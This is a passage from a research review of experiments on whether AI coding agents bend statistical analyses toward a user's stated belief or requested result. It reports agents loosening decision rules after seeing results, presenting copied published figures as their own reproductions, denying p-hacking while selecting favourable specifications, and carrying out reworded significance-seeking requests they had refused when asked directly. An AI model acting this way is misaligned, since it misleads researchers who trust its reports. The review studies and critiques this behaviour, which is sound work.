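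What happened afterwards has two possible explanations. The agents may have needed to see results before they could favour the convenient ones, or the repeated reminders may have gradually strengthened the stance. Results and reminders accumulated together, so an agent in round ten had seen ninety results and read ten reminders. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could keep the ten rounds and remove the reminders, or keep the persona and ask for a single model. Removing the sentence about approaching the analysis from a perspective would show how much that wording contributes.

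The gap between two agents with opposite stances also doesn't show how far each persona moved from neutral, and one persona could account for most of it. To tell whether a stated opinion has distorted an analysis, a user needs to compare it with an analysis from a prompt that states no opinion.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) provides some evidence that belief can matter without a persona. The agents analysed identical numbers under two descriptions, one that fitted beliefs the models already had and one that opposed them. In the medical version, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently concluded that there was an effect when the description fitted their beliefs, but not when it opposed them. The difference was largest in this domain, where the gap in prior belief was also large.

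But such a difference is not necessarily a bias, because prior evidence can justify a more cautious verdict. The persona experiment is stronger evidence of motivated reasoning, because the agents' beliefs affected which analyses they ran and reported.

### The comparison with human teams

The persona gap is a result in its own right, even without a comparison to humans. The claim that agents reproduce 72% of the human ideological gap is much less secure, partly because the human groups were not sorted by ideology.

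Miao and colleagues labelled human teams with high belief in the hypothesis "anti-immigration" and those with low belief "pro-immigration". But in the human data, belief in the hypothesis was almost uncorrelated with attitude to immigration policy. Borjas and Breznau report that, averaged over models, 65% of the members of pro-immigration teams believed the hypothesis, compared with 73% in anti-immigration teams. Many teams that favoured relaxed immigration laws could therefore have received the "anti-immigration" label.

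The team counts differ as a result. Miao and colleagues have 897 models from 42 teams, and 516 of those models are labeled anti-immigration. When Borjas and Breznau sorted teams by politics, 134 models had that label.

Sorting by belief has some merit, because the personas also include a belief about what the evidence shows. But the researchers' beliefs were much closer together than the personas'. About 55% of the researchers expected immigration to reduce support somewhat, and 37% expected no effect. Very few expected an increase, so the pro-immigration persona, which thinks immigration may raise support, had almost no human counterpart.

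The direction of the human labels is also uncertain. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues released their data and code as *The Hidden Universe of Data-Analysis*, where they warn that their analysis reversed the coding of belief in the hypothesis by mistake, though the original survey answers are correct. Miao and colleagues do not mention correcting the variable. If they used the reversed version, the teams they call anti-immigration are the ones that doubted the hypothesis, and the gap between the human teams is in the opposite direction to their beliefs.

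In Borjas and Breznau's regression, a team whose members all believed the hypothesis reported effects 0.012 lower than a team with no believers, with a standard error of 0.016. This estimate is consistent with a modest effect in line with belief, no effect, or a small effect in the opposite direction.

The tasks also differed. The 42 human teams contributed an average of about 21 models each and did not have to choose one as a headline. The agents did, and their gap widened at that step, so it would be fairer to compare the human gap with the agents' gap before selection. The agents' data also covered 46 countries, while the human teams' data covered 31.

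The alleged coding error in the human study probably does not affect this comparison. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* attributes the error to the controls for academic discipline, and Miao and colleagues used a simple difference between two groups of teams, without those controls.

The human gap of 0.028 may still be open to another objection, because Auspurg and Brüderl also criticise how Borjas and Breznau constructed the estimates themselves, and Miao and colleagues took their human effects from that study. The gap is unaffected by the coding dispute only because it is a different comparison. It sorts teams by another variable and makes no adjustment for other differences between them, whereas the published ideological effect depends on adjusting for skill and discipline.

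## Same estimates, different verdicts: Claude Code and Codex on the immigration question

Miao and colleagues compared the effects their agents reported. In a June 2026 study of the same question, Alizadeh and colleagues also recorded each agent's verdict. A stated belief had little effect on the average estimates or the verdicts. But an instruction to look for support raised the share of one agent's verdicts that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while its estimates changed far less.

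### The task and the three prompts

Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts, so the two agents completed 120 runs in total, and neither had any memory of earlier runs. The agents had the ISSP surveys and data on each country, but no analysis code.

In each run, the agent first wrote a plan of up to 750 words without doing any analysis. It then had to follow the plan, except for small, documented changes. The analysis had to cover all six welfare questions and focus on advanced welfare states. Finally, the agent chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. The task gave no rule for choosing among them.

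The neutral prompt assigns no belief, but it leans slightly against the hypothesis. It states that an earlier study found no general effect and sets the goal of testing whether that null result is robust. This may be one reason few neutral runs ended with a verdict supporting the hypothesis.

The belief prompt casts the agent as a social scientist who is convinced that immigration greatly weakens support for social policy and therefore wants stricter immigration laws. The search instruction tells the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and to select the results that best fit the hypothesis. The paper's methods section describes this instruction as a request to audit the earlier null result, which would be much milder, but the results section is more reliable here because it quotes the wording.

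Both stances appear to have been added to the neutral task, because the methods section describes the neutral prompt as the version with no prefix. If so, agents told to search for favourable results also received the neutral task's conflicting instruction to follow a plan and not tune the results.

### The design layer and the verdict layer

Alizadeh and colleagues divide an analysis into two layers. The design layer contains the choices about measures, countries, models, standard errors and robustness checks, which produce the estimates. The verdict layer contains the rule that turns those estimates into a verdict and the faithful reporting of its result.

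*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the study by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, treats the rule and its application as separate layers. This distinction is useful because an agent can go wrong in either layer, by writing a loose rule or none at all, or by writing a strict rule and then ignoring it.

Variety in design is valuable because many specifications show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex produced 18, close to the number from a typical human team. But an agent with 53 estimates and no fixed way to judge them can choose among many conclusions. The paper therefore argues for varied designs and a disciplined way of reaching the verdict.

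The table shows the results for each layer. Significance is at the two-sided 5% level, and negative estimates favour the hypothesis. The percentages are shares calculated within each run, then averaged across runs.

| | Neutral | Belief prompt | Search instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significant negative estimates | 18.7% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: significant positive estimates | 3.8% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
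| Claude Code: verdicts of support | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significant negative estimates | 23.4% | 26.5% | 24.7% |
| Codex: significant positive estimates | 15.8% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Codex: verdicts of support | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

### The belief prompt changed methods more than results

Under the belief prompt, the average estimate for both agents went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations of support, a tiny move away from the assigned belief. Both agents gave slightly more "support" verdicts. Claude Code's rose from 2 of 20 to 5 of 20, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

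The belief may still have affected verdicts. The rise for Claude Code is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 38 points. Combining the two agents' runs gives a rise of 10 points, with an interval from about −6 to 27. These data are consistent with a belief prompt that had no effect or one that made support twice as likely.

The agents' methods changed more visibly. Claude Code used a wider set of countries. The share of its models that included Italy rose from 58% to 95%, and the share that included Portugal rose from 50% to 85%. Codex kept roughly the same countries and made its models more elaborate, mainly by adding country and year fixed effects. The next table lists some of the choices that changed most and the share of models that used each one.

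| Choice | Neutral | Belief prompt | Search instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: ordinary least squares | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Claude Code: country and year fixed effects | 67% | 49% | 45% |
| Claude Code: control for type of welfare state | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| Codex: country and year fixed effects | 36% | 65% | 56% |
| Codex: 1990 survey wave | 11% | 36% | 34% |
| Codex: control for multiculturalism policy | 67% | 44% | 28% |

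Alizadeh and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in any single choice under the belief prompt. They also found almost no correlation between the two agents' changes (−0.03) and concluded that an audit designed for one agent may miss what another does.

In every row of the table, the belief prompt and the search instruction changed the choice in the same direction. Any stance in favour of the hypothesis might have this effect. But both comparisons use the same 20 neutral runs, so if those runs happened to be unusual, both stances would appear to cause the same shift. A second batch of neutral runs would distinguish between these explanations.

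The wider set of countries may also be partly a measurement error. The researchers identified the choices by searching the agents' files for text patterns, and describe the resulting codes as approximations. According to these codes, 13 countries, including Sweden, Norway and Denmark, each appear in exactly 61.22% of Claude Code's neutral models. An analyst studying advanced welfare states would have little reason to leave out all of Scandinavia. Some runs may have left it out anyway, but the search may also have missed the country lists in those runs' files.

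Another of these codes is clearly wrong. It assigns 61% of Claude Code's neutral models to runs that found support for the hypothesis, but the researchers found only two such runs when they read the conclusions themselves. The largest run had 107 of the 1,058 models, so two runs can account for at most 20%. The verdicts in the first table come from reading the conclusions by hand, not from the pattern search.

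Two of Claude Code's runs show how a belief can enter an analysis without changing the averages. In one, the agent wrote in its plan, "I expect the hypothesis to receive support", and described a test designed to be better at detecting an effect. It then reached a verdict of "lack of support", but pointed out in its conclusion that 16 of 20 estimates were negative.

In the other run, the agent required only a significant result on a combined welfare scale and the predicted sign on four of the six questions. It declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050. Alizadeh and colleagues compare this with the neutral run of the same number, whose rule required four significant questions and several successful robustness checks. The two runs are matched only by number, so the comparison does not show that the belief led the agent to write a weaker rule than it otherwise would have.

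### The contrast with human analysts

Alizadeh and colleagues present the stable estimates as a way that agents differ from people. They sorted the human teams into thirds by attitude to immigration policy. The average estimate was −0.013 in the third with the most restrictive views and −0.001 in the middle third.

This benchmark is weak because Borjas and Breznau counted only nine anti-immigration teams, so most of the 24 teams in the "anti-immigration" third must have been moderate by their definition. The human verdicts also did not differ between the groups. In each group, 2 of 24 teams declared support, which gives no sign that the human teams' verdicts were more biased than those of the agents with the belief prompt.

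The researchers also checked whether the agents changed the same choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to ideology, such as the measure of immigration and the survey waves. Across eight choices, the correlation between the agents' changes and the ideological differences among humans was −0.27 for Claude Code and 0.31 for Codex.

The paper's conclusion that neither agent strongly reproduced the human pattern is reasonable for Claude Code but too confident for Codex. If Codex had reproduced the human differences exactly, the slope relating its differences to the human ones would be 1. The reported slope is 0.25, but with eight data points its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.0.

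### The search instruction reversed one agent's verdicts

With the search instruction, Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 2 of 20 under the neutral prompt. If the prompt had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million experiments. Codex declared support in 3 runs under the neutral prompt and 5 with the search instruction, a difference that could easily be chance.

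Claude Code also clustered its standard errors less often, with the share of its models that did so falling from 35.9% to 19.5%. Unclustered standard errors tend to be too small in data like these, which could help explain why significant negative estimates became more common.

The fall in clustering may be less serious than it looks, because the count includes only explicit clustering commands, and multilevel models account for groups without one. Claude Code used ordinary least squares much less often under this prompt, so some of the models without a clustering command may not have needed one.

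The change in fixed effects does not look like an efficient search for support. Claude Code used country and year fixed effects in 45.3% of its models, down from 66.6%, while Codex went from 36.2% to 55.9%. In the persona experiment, country fixed effects made negative estimates slightly more likely. If the same held here, Claude Code, the agent whose verdicts changed, moved away from a choice that helped the hypothesis, while Codex moved towards it.

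### Missing verdict rules explain little of the change

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the new verdicts mainly to Claude Code leaving verdict rules out of its plans. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans had an explicit rule, and six of those rules were demanding, requiring a certain number of significant results, such as on four of the six welfare questions. Under the search instruction, eight plans had a rule, and only two of those rules were demanding. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 ended in support.

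Missing rules can't explain most of the change, although they do make it easier to declare support. The paper's counts show that support rose sharply whether or not the plan included a rule. Both supportive verdicts in the neutral runs came from the nine runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Under the search instruction, 10 to 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from runs without a rule, so the other six to eight came from the eight runs that had one.

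A simple calculation shows how little omission adds. Suppose that the runs had become less likely to include a rule, as they did under the search instruction, but that nothing else had changed. Runs without a rule would still have found support 2/9 of the time, and runs with a rule never. The support rate would then have been

(12/20) × (2/9) + (8/20) × 0 ≈ 13%.

So omission by itself would have raised the support rate from 10% to 13%, not to 90%.

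The belief prompt reduced the number of demanding rules from six to two, as the search instruction did, but only five runs ended in support. None of Codex's neutral plans contained an explicit rule section, and only three of those runs found support. An agent without an explicit rule can therefore still reach a cautious verdict if nothing in the prompt pushes it toward finding support.

The exact number of plans with an explicit rule is uncertain. For Claude Code, the paper's text gives 12 under the neutral prompt and 11 under the belief prompt, while a figure caption gives 11 and 9. For Codex under the belief prompt, the text gives one, while the figure in Alizadeh and colleagues' earlier draft shows two. Whether a sentence counts as a rule is partly a judgment call, so small differences between prompts mean little. The calculation above uses 11 because the paper uses that number in discussing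 the search instruction.

The use of rules in the conclusions changed more. Under the neutral prompt, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan about how to judge the evidence. Under the search instruction, only two did, even though eight plans contained such a rule.

In three runs, Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agent had loosened its standard:

- In run 6, the agent introduced a new test after seeing the results, calling it "the decision rule I commit to here". It declared support because 16 of 18 main estimates had the predicted sign.
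- In run 10, the agent's plan called for a test on a combined welfare scale, which was not significant. The agent acknowledged that the conclusion was "sensitive to the choice of summary statistic" and used a looser count instead.
- In run 4, the agent based its case on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10.

The 18 estimates in run 6 come from one dataset, so they are correlated, and the count of negative estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If they were independent and there was no effect, at least 16 would be negative less than 0.1% of the time. The agent's rule ignored the correlation, as well as the size and precision of each estimate.

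Codex changed its rules in another way. The number of its runs that used a looser rule, accepting a significant result on either stock or flow, rose from one to five. But Codex kept the usual significance threshold and rarely declared support.

### Selection or interpretation

The paper's conclusion that the bias lies in interpretation rather than estimation is only partly right, because an agent can change its verdict by selecting different estimates without interpreting any of them differently.

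Under the neutral prompt, an average Claude Code run had about ten significant negative estimates (18.7% of 53). An agent prompted to support the hypothesis could make one of these its main result and treat the rest as secondary. This would greatly change the reported result without changing the distribution of estimates. In a similar step in Miao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between opposed personas widened when agents chose a headline result.

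The search instruction called for this kind of selection, so Claude Code's verdicts show obedience as well as weak judgment. Alizadeh and colleagues caution against reading them as deliberate deception. A more careful agent could have reported the most favourable analysis, as instructed, and still chosen "lack of support" as its verdict on the evidence as a whole.

Researchers could separate selection from interpretation by recording which estimate Claude Code treats as the main one in each conclusion. Selection would explain the new verdicts if Claude Code cited different estimates under the two prompts, and interpretation would explain them if Claude Code cited similar estimates but described them more favourably.

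### Did the estimates really stay the same?

The claim that estimates barely moved under the search instruction depends on overlapping confidence intervals, but two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If two averages have the same standard error *s*, their 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92*s* apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so the difference is already significant at 2.77*s*.

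The intervals in this experiment overlap a good deal, so the differences may well be non-significant. That would not show that the estimates did not change. With 20 runs per prompt, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs, and it will often miss smaller ones. To support a claim of no change, the researchers would have to name the smallest shift that matters and show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes shifts that large.

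Claude Code's share of significant negative estimates rose by 7.3 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly 40%. That is small compared with the change in its verdicts, but it is not obviously zero.

The figures for Codex fit the paper's interpretation less well. Its share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Such estimates contradict the hypothesis, so an analysis with fewer of them is more favourable to it, even if the number of supporting results stays the same. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, since the prompt asked for negative effects and the negative share barely rose.

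The negative share minus the positive share gives the balance in favour of the hypothesis. This balance rose from 7.6 to 19.7 points for Codex, a gain of 12.1, and from 14.9 to 21.7 for Claude Code, a gain of 6.8. By this measure, Codex's estimates moved further towards the hypothesis than Claude Code's, although Codex's verdicts hardly changed. A general loss of precision would not explain the shift, because it should have made significant negative estimates less common too.

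The shift in Codex's estimates could still be due to chance. Its balance also rose under the belief prompt, to 16.8 points. Both stances might have affected its choices, or the 20 neutral runs might have had an unusually high number of positive results. Claude Code's verdicts changed far more than its estimates, but Codex may have shown the opposite pattern, so "same estimates, different verdicts" is a broader claim than the experiment supports.

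The set-up may also have kept the estimates from shifting. The agents had to write a plan before they saw any results and then follow it, which left little room for the gradual drift that Miao and colleagues observed over ten rounds. If the rule against tuning results still applied, changing the verdict was the easiest way for Claude Code to satisfy the search instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the separation of estimates and verdicts as the less secure of their findings, because it is clearest for one agent under one prompt.

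### A similar prompt in a test of reproducibility

A companion study, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), used almost the same wording on a task with known answers. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, is built from 54 published papers. The agents receive a paper's data and code, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. Ten of the 221 questions can't be answered because the necessary data are missing, so the correct answer to those is "No Data".

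The models were slightly older: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex. Each agent ran the benchmark three times under each of three conditions: with only the data and code, with the published paper added, and with both the paper and a confirmatory prompt added. The prompt begins with a wish to report uncertainty transparently, followed by an instruction to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to those in the paper.

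| Accuracy | Data and code | With the paper | With the paper and confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: all 221 questions | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code: ten questions without data | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex: all 221 questions | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex: ten questions without data | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

On the ten questions without data, the agents that erred took numbers from the published paper and presented them as their own results. Someone relying on such an answer would believe the agent had reproduced a finding that it had only copied.

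Alizadeh and colleagues report that the confirmatory prompt reduced accuracy on these questions from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. However, Claude Code's 100% comes from runs without the paper, while Codex's 90% comes from runs with it. When Claude Code has the paper both with and without the prompt, its accuracy rises from 63.3% to 70.0% (from 19 to 21 correct answers out of 30). The paper alone had already led Claude Code to copy results, and the prompt did not make this worse.

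Codex did get worse, from 27 correct answers to 18, but these were repeated attempts at only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its overall accuracy improved, largely because the share of questions on which its run failed fell from 12.2% with the paper alone to 0.5% with the confirmatory prompt. Pressure to match the published result seems to have made Codex more persistent, which helped when the code needed repair but lowered its accuracy when the data did not exist.

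Claude Code followed the search instruction on the immigration question and Codex mostly did not, but on the benchmark the confirmatory prompt harmed Codex's results and not Claude Code's. The models and tasks differed between the two studies, so this reversal has several possible causes. Still, an agent's resistance in one study is not a good guide to how it will behave in another.

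## Requests for significant results in four published studies

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (February 2026), Asher and colleagues gave the two agents data from four published political science papers and varied how strongly the prompt pressed for a significant result. According to Balani and Panda's summary of the experiment in *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even under an explicit request for significance, which the agents refused as scientific misconduct. But some rewording of the request led to a search through specifications that the direct request had not prompted.

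### Null results as a test of p-hacking

All four papers reported null or near-null results, which makes p-hacking easier to recognise. An agent that repeats the published analysis will find little or no effect, so a large or significant estimate has to come from a different specification.

Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for significance. With ten runs for each combination, the experiment had

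4 papers × 8 prompts × 10 runs × 2 models = 640 sessions.

The total number of runs is large, but each prompt was run only ten times on each paper. If an agent refuses in all ten, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 74%, since an agent with that rate would refuse ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it refuses in all 40 runs across the four papers, the rate is probably above 93%.

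Small shifts in the estimates are also hard to detect. A comparison of two prompts on one paper has an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the shift is at least about 1.3 times the standard deviation between runs. This threshold may be tiny in absolute terms, because agents that fit nearly the same regression get nearly the same estimate. The evidence for stability is therefore strongest on papers where the neutral runs agree closely.

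As Balani and Panda point out, the experiment also tested only pressure to find a significant result. It can't show whether the agents would resist a request to make a real effect disappear, which a company might want when testing its own product for side effects.

### What a refusal shows

Unlike the models that refused, the agents Bertran and colleagues tested followed search instructions. That study used older models and its prompts listed specific methods, so either the models or the wording could explain the difference.

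An agent that refuses the request may still run the standard analysis and give the user a sound estimate, or it may stop without an estimate, in which case the run drops out of the average. If seven of ten runs stop and the other three give the standard estimate, the average is the same as if all ten had given it, but most users get no analysis. An average that looks stable should therefore be reported with the rate of refusals that produce no estimate.

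Refusals also depend on whether the agent recognises a request as misconduct. A reworded request led the agents to search, so their refusals don't show that they would avoid the same analyses in general. Alizadeh and colleagues note that a researcher acting in good faith can set off a search for a preferred specification just by framing a reproduction task around the expected results. An agent has little reason to refuse such a prompt, and ordinary users are likely to write one. Many researchers regularly use coding agents, including 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists in an early 2026 survey cited by Gunsilius and colleagues.

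Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models with requests that ranged from genuine curiosity to blatant academic fraud. All the major models could be used for fraud or junk science, but the Claude versions were the most resistant to repeated requests for fraud. A model that always refuses to write a paper with false data could still grant a request for a significant result, because that request can be met with real data and regressions that are each defensible.

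Balani and Panda's own experiment included a request of the second kind. They gave a model a fixed summary of results and told it to make the most persuasive positive case. Another model, used as a judge, flagged only 5 of the experiment's 480 reports as making a result look better than the evidence supported. Even if all five were among the 120 reports written under that instruction, the rate would be only about 4%. However, the model had no data to analyse, so it could not try different specifications.

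### Requests that agents accept

Gunsilius and colleagues asked their agents for "one compelling, defensible finding", so they requested a striking result but did not openly request misconduct. All four agents reported significant results in most runs on the simulated data with no true effects. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, which are newer than the models Asher and colleagues tested, so newer models do not reliably avoid the problem.

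The two experiments differ in their wording, and only the agents in the simulation could choose the hypothesis and drop a question as soon as the answer was uninteresting.

Gunsilius and colleagues also used real data, and the agents' behaviour varied. They reran each agent on subsamples of the data to see whether it picked the same analysis more often when that analysis looked favourable. In one test, the data came from a well-known 1994 study by David Card and Alan Krueger, and the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so its choice did not depend on the results, though the analysis could still be a poor one.

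On the data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the analysis was significant. In other cases, agents selected strongly on the results and claimed that they had not. An agent's objection at the start of a session, or its later statement that it avoided p-hacking, is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't p-hack.

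Findings of this kind may not last. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the claims had expired, including six of the eleven on sycophancy and deception, and another 34% had weakened. For example, models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but they had become more likely to adjust praise to the user's preference. They were still susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, but less so than before. These trends do not show whether current agents would still refuse the direct request or respond to the reworded one, and finding out would require running the 640 sessions again.

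### Why the research design matters

A search can inflate an estimate only if defensible specifications give different results. Balani and Panda write that the inflation in Asher and colleagues' experiment was larger in research designs that allowed more analytic flexibility, but they don't give its size. The training-centre survey can show why a randomised experiment usually allows less flexibility than an observational study.

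Suppose that half of the 6,400 workers attend a course, that attendance has no effect on wages, and that the survey drew workers individually, so clustering is unnecessary. The standard error is 0.012, as before. Suppose also that ambition affects wages, so that a worker who is one standard deviation more ambitious earns 0.15 more on the log scale. Leaving ambition out of the regression then changes the estimate by

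0.15 × (average ambition of attenders − average ambition of others).

If a lottery decides who attends, the two groups differ in ambition only by chance. With 3,200 workers in each group, the typical difference is √(1/3200 + 1/3200) = 0.025 standard deviations. Leaving out ambition therefore moves the estimate by about 0.004, a third of the standard error. An analyst who runs the regression with and without ambition and reports whichever version is more significant gets a false positive about 6.5% of the time instead of 5%.

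If workers choose whether to attend the course, those who attend may be more ambitious, say by 0.2 standard deviations. Leaving ambition out of the regression then shifts the estimate by 0.03, or 2.5 standard errors. The result is significant about 70% of the time, even though the course has no effect.

Larger samples make the problem in the observational study worse. With four times as many workers, the standard error halves to 0.006. In the lottery, the typical shift also halves, so the analyst gains nothing from the extra data. In the observational study, the shift is still 0.03, which is now five standard errors, so the false result looks almost certain.

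Few surveys measure ambition, so an analyst has to use substitutes such as education or past jobs. Each substitute removes a different part of the bias, and the data alone can't show which set of controls is right. An agent under pressure can choose any of these sets and defend the choice. In the lottery, any set of controls measured before the draw gives an estimate of the same effect, so the agent has much less to gain from choosing among them.

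However, randomisation doesn't stop analysts from searching through the other choices for a significant result. When Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments, flexible analysis still produced many false positives. A randomised experiment leaves little room for this search if it also has one main outcome and a fixed sample.

The coding trial that Bertran and colleagues used was also randomised, but its estimate was borderline, so small changes to the analysis could reverse the verdict. Similar changes would usually leave an estimate near zero non-significant. A search for a significant result in experimental data can therefore fail partly because the original estimate was near zero, and it may succeed more often when the estimate is borderline.

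Four papers are too few to separate the effect of research design from the effects of other differences between them, including topic, sample size and the number of variables in the file. Even if flexibility and inflation were unrelated, the four papers would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order on both. A better test would use one question and two versions of the data. An experimenter could give some agents the results of a randomised trial and give others the same treated group with a comparison group taken from a general survey. Any difference in how far the agents inflated the estimate would then come from the design.

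### What a published estimate can be used for

The published estimates give each dataset a reference point. Let P be the published estimate, Aₙ the agents' average under a neutral prompt and Aₛ their average under a request for significance. Then

(Aₛ − P) − (Aₙ − P) = Aₛ − Aₙ.

The published estimate cancels out, so an error in it does not affect the measured effect of the prompt. Such an error matters only when checking whether agents with a neutral prompt get the same answer as the original researchers.

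It does not cancel if an experimenter measures error only as each estimate's distance from the published one. Suppose the published estimate and the neutral agents' estimate are both 0.01, and agents under pressure get 0.03. If the true effect is 0.04, the agents under pressure are further from the published estimate but closer to the truth. Their method is still unsound, because they would have moved their estimates upwards whatever the true effect was.

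Published estimates can be wrong for the same reasons as an agent's. The original researchers also chose among specifications, and journals have tended to prefer significant results, which makes published effects too large on average. Null results are less affected by that preference, which is another reason to build a test on them. But a null result may only mean the study was imprecise. An estimate of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.05, so an agent that reports 0.04 has not contradicted it.

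An agent may also agree with a published estimate because it saw the paper in training, a problem that Bertran and colleagues met in their pilot runs on the soccer data. An agent that recognises a dataset and remembers its published null result has a reason to report an estimate near zero under any prompt. The stability that Asher and colleagues found would then overstate how well agents resist pressure on new data. An experimenter could check this by adding a known effect to the outcome, so that the remembered answer is no longer correct.

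## Known answers and fixed evidence: tests that isolate interpretation

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, asked fourteen language models whether hospitals raise their prices after a merger. They avoided the uncertainty of published estimates by simulating data with a known effect, so they could tell whether a prompt moved a model towards the truth or away from it. The models had to run the analysis themselves. Other experiments instead give a model fixed written evidence, so a different verdict can come only from how the model reads or presents it.

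### A simulated hospital merger

The dataset contains monthly prices in six departments at 50 hospitals from 2014 to 2018, about 14,500 observations. Eighteen hospitals merge within a year of January 2016, and the other 32 do not. The merger eventually raises prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and has no effect in the other three departments. The increases build up gradually, taking up to two years. Prices also trend upward, vary by season and fluctuate randomly, so a simple comparison of prices before and after the merger gives the wrong answer.

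The standard method for such data is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at unmerged hospitals from the change at merged ones:

effect = (merged after − merged before) − (unmerged after − unmerged before).

The general trend cancels out because it affects both groups.

Even with simulated data, the right answer depends on the estimand. At the end of 2018, the average effect is 8.3% in the three affected departments and 4.17% across all six. A correctly specified regression that averages over every department and the whole period after the merger gives 1.8%, because it includes months before prices had fully risen. Allen and Peterson treat 4.17% as the ideal answer and 1.8% as second best. But they ask models only for "the effect", so a model that reports 1.8% may have correctly estimated a different quantity.

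In the neutral prompt, the user wants to determine whether hospitals raise prices. In the second, the user wants to show that they do, and in the third, that they do not. Both of these prompts tell the model to use the dataset to show it. Allen and Peterson ran each prompt 30 times on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and 15 times on Google's four models because those cost more. They then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops and the prices as revenue, for a total of 2,160 runs.

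In the two directional prompts, the user names a result and asks for it, so each prompt is a short instruction to search for that result. Allen and Peterson consider the user's wish irrelevant to the analysis. They accept that a helpful model might present its findings charitably, but argue that it should not change its conclusion. Under that standard, a model asked to show that prices did not rise could still point to the three unaffected departments, as long as it reported that prices rose in the others.

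Among the most accurate models, the prompt to show an increase generally raised the estimates, and the prompt to show no increase moved them towards zero. The shift towards zero was especially strong for the newest models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The average effect is positive under every reasonable estimand, so this shift took their estimates further from the truth.

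The upward shifts are harder to judge. An estimate that rises from 1.8% to 4% gets closer to the effect at the end of the period. Few models accounted for the price increases building up gradually, and those that did were mostly frontier models prompted to show an increase. In those runs, the user's wish for a large effect may have led the model to a better specification.

### Whether capable models shift more

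Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability trade off. The models that came closest to the truth under the neutral prompt generally shifted most when the user wanted to show no increase, and newer models were both more accurate and less stable. Allen and Peterson explain this by arguing that capable models can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and can better infer what the user wants. The pattern also appeared in the shop version, but that is not an independent test because it uses the same numbers under different labels.

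The size of the trade-off depends on how they measured it. For each department, they calculated how far a model complied with the prompt to show no increase:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

They then averaged this over the six departments. An estimate that falls from 2% to zero scores 100%, while one that falls from 10% to 8% scores 20%, even though both moved by two percentage points. A model that wrongly reports a large effect can therefore look more stable than an accurate one. The problem is worst in the three unaffected departments, where an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero and a change from 0.1% to −0.1% counts as 200% compliance.

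The accuracy score has a different weakness. It measures the average distance between a model's estimates and the true effects in the six departments, and it applies the overall estimate to every department if the model gives no breakdown. Suppose that a model reports the same overall effect of *c* per cent in every run, with *c* between 0 and 7. Its average error is

[(8 − *c*) + (10 − *c*) + (7 − *c*) + 3*c*] / 6 = 25/6 ≈ 4.2 percentage points,

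whatever the value of *c*. A model that finds no effect gets the same score as one that reports 1.8% or 4.17%. This assumes that the score uses each department's own effect, as the paper's main description says, although the note to its formula mentions the 4.17% average instead.

Two other results support the trade-off without relying on these scores. The newest models' average estimates fell sharply when they were prompted to show no increase. Allen and Peterson also graded each analysis out of nine, with points for fixed effects, clustered standard errors, the gradual build-up, a plausible overall estimate and the right departments. The models with the best grades under the neutral prompt lost the most under pressure, but they also had the most points to lose. The experiment gives good evidence that capability did not protect these models, but weaker evidence that it made them more susceptible,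 since the fourteen models also differ in how their developers trained them.

### Political identity and numerical evidence

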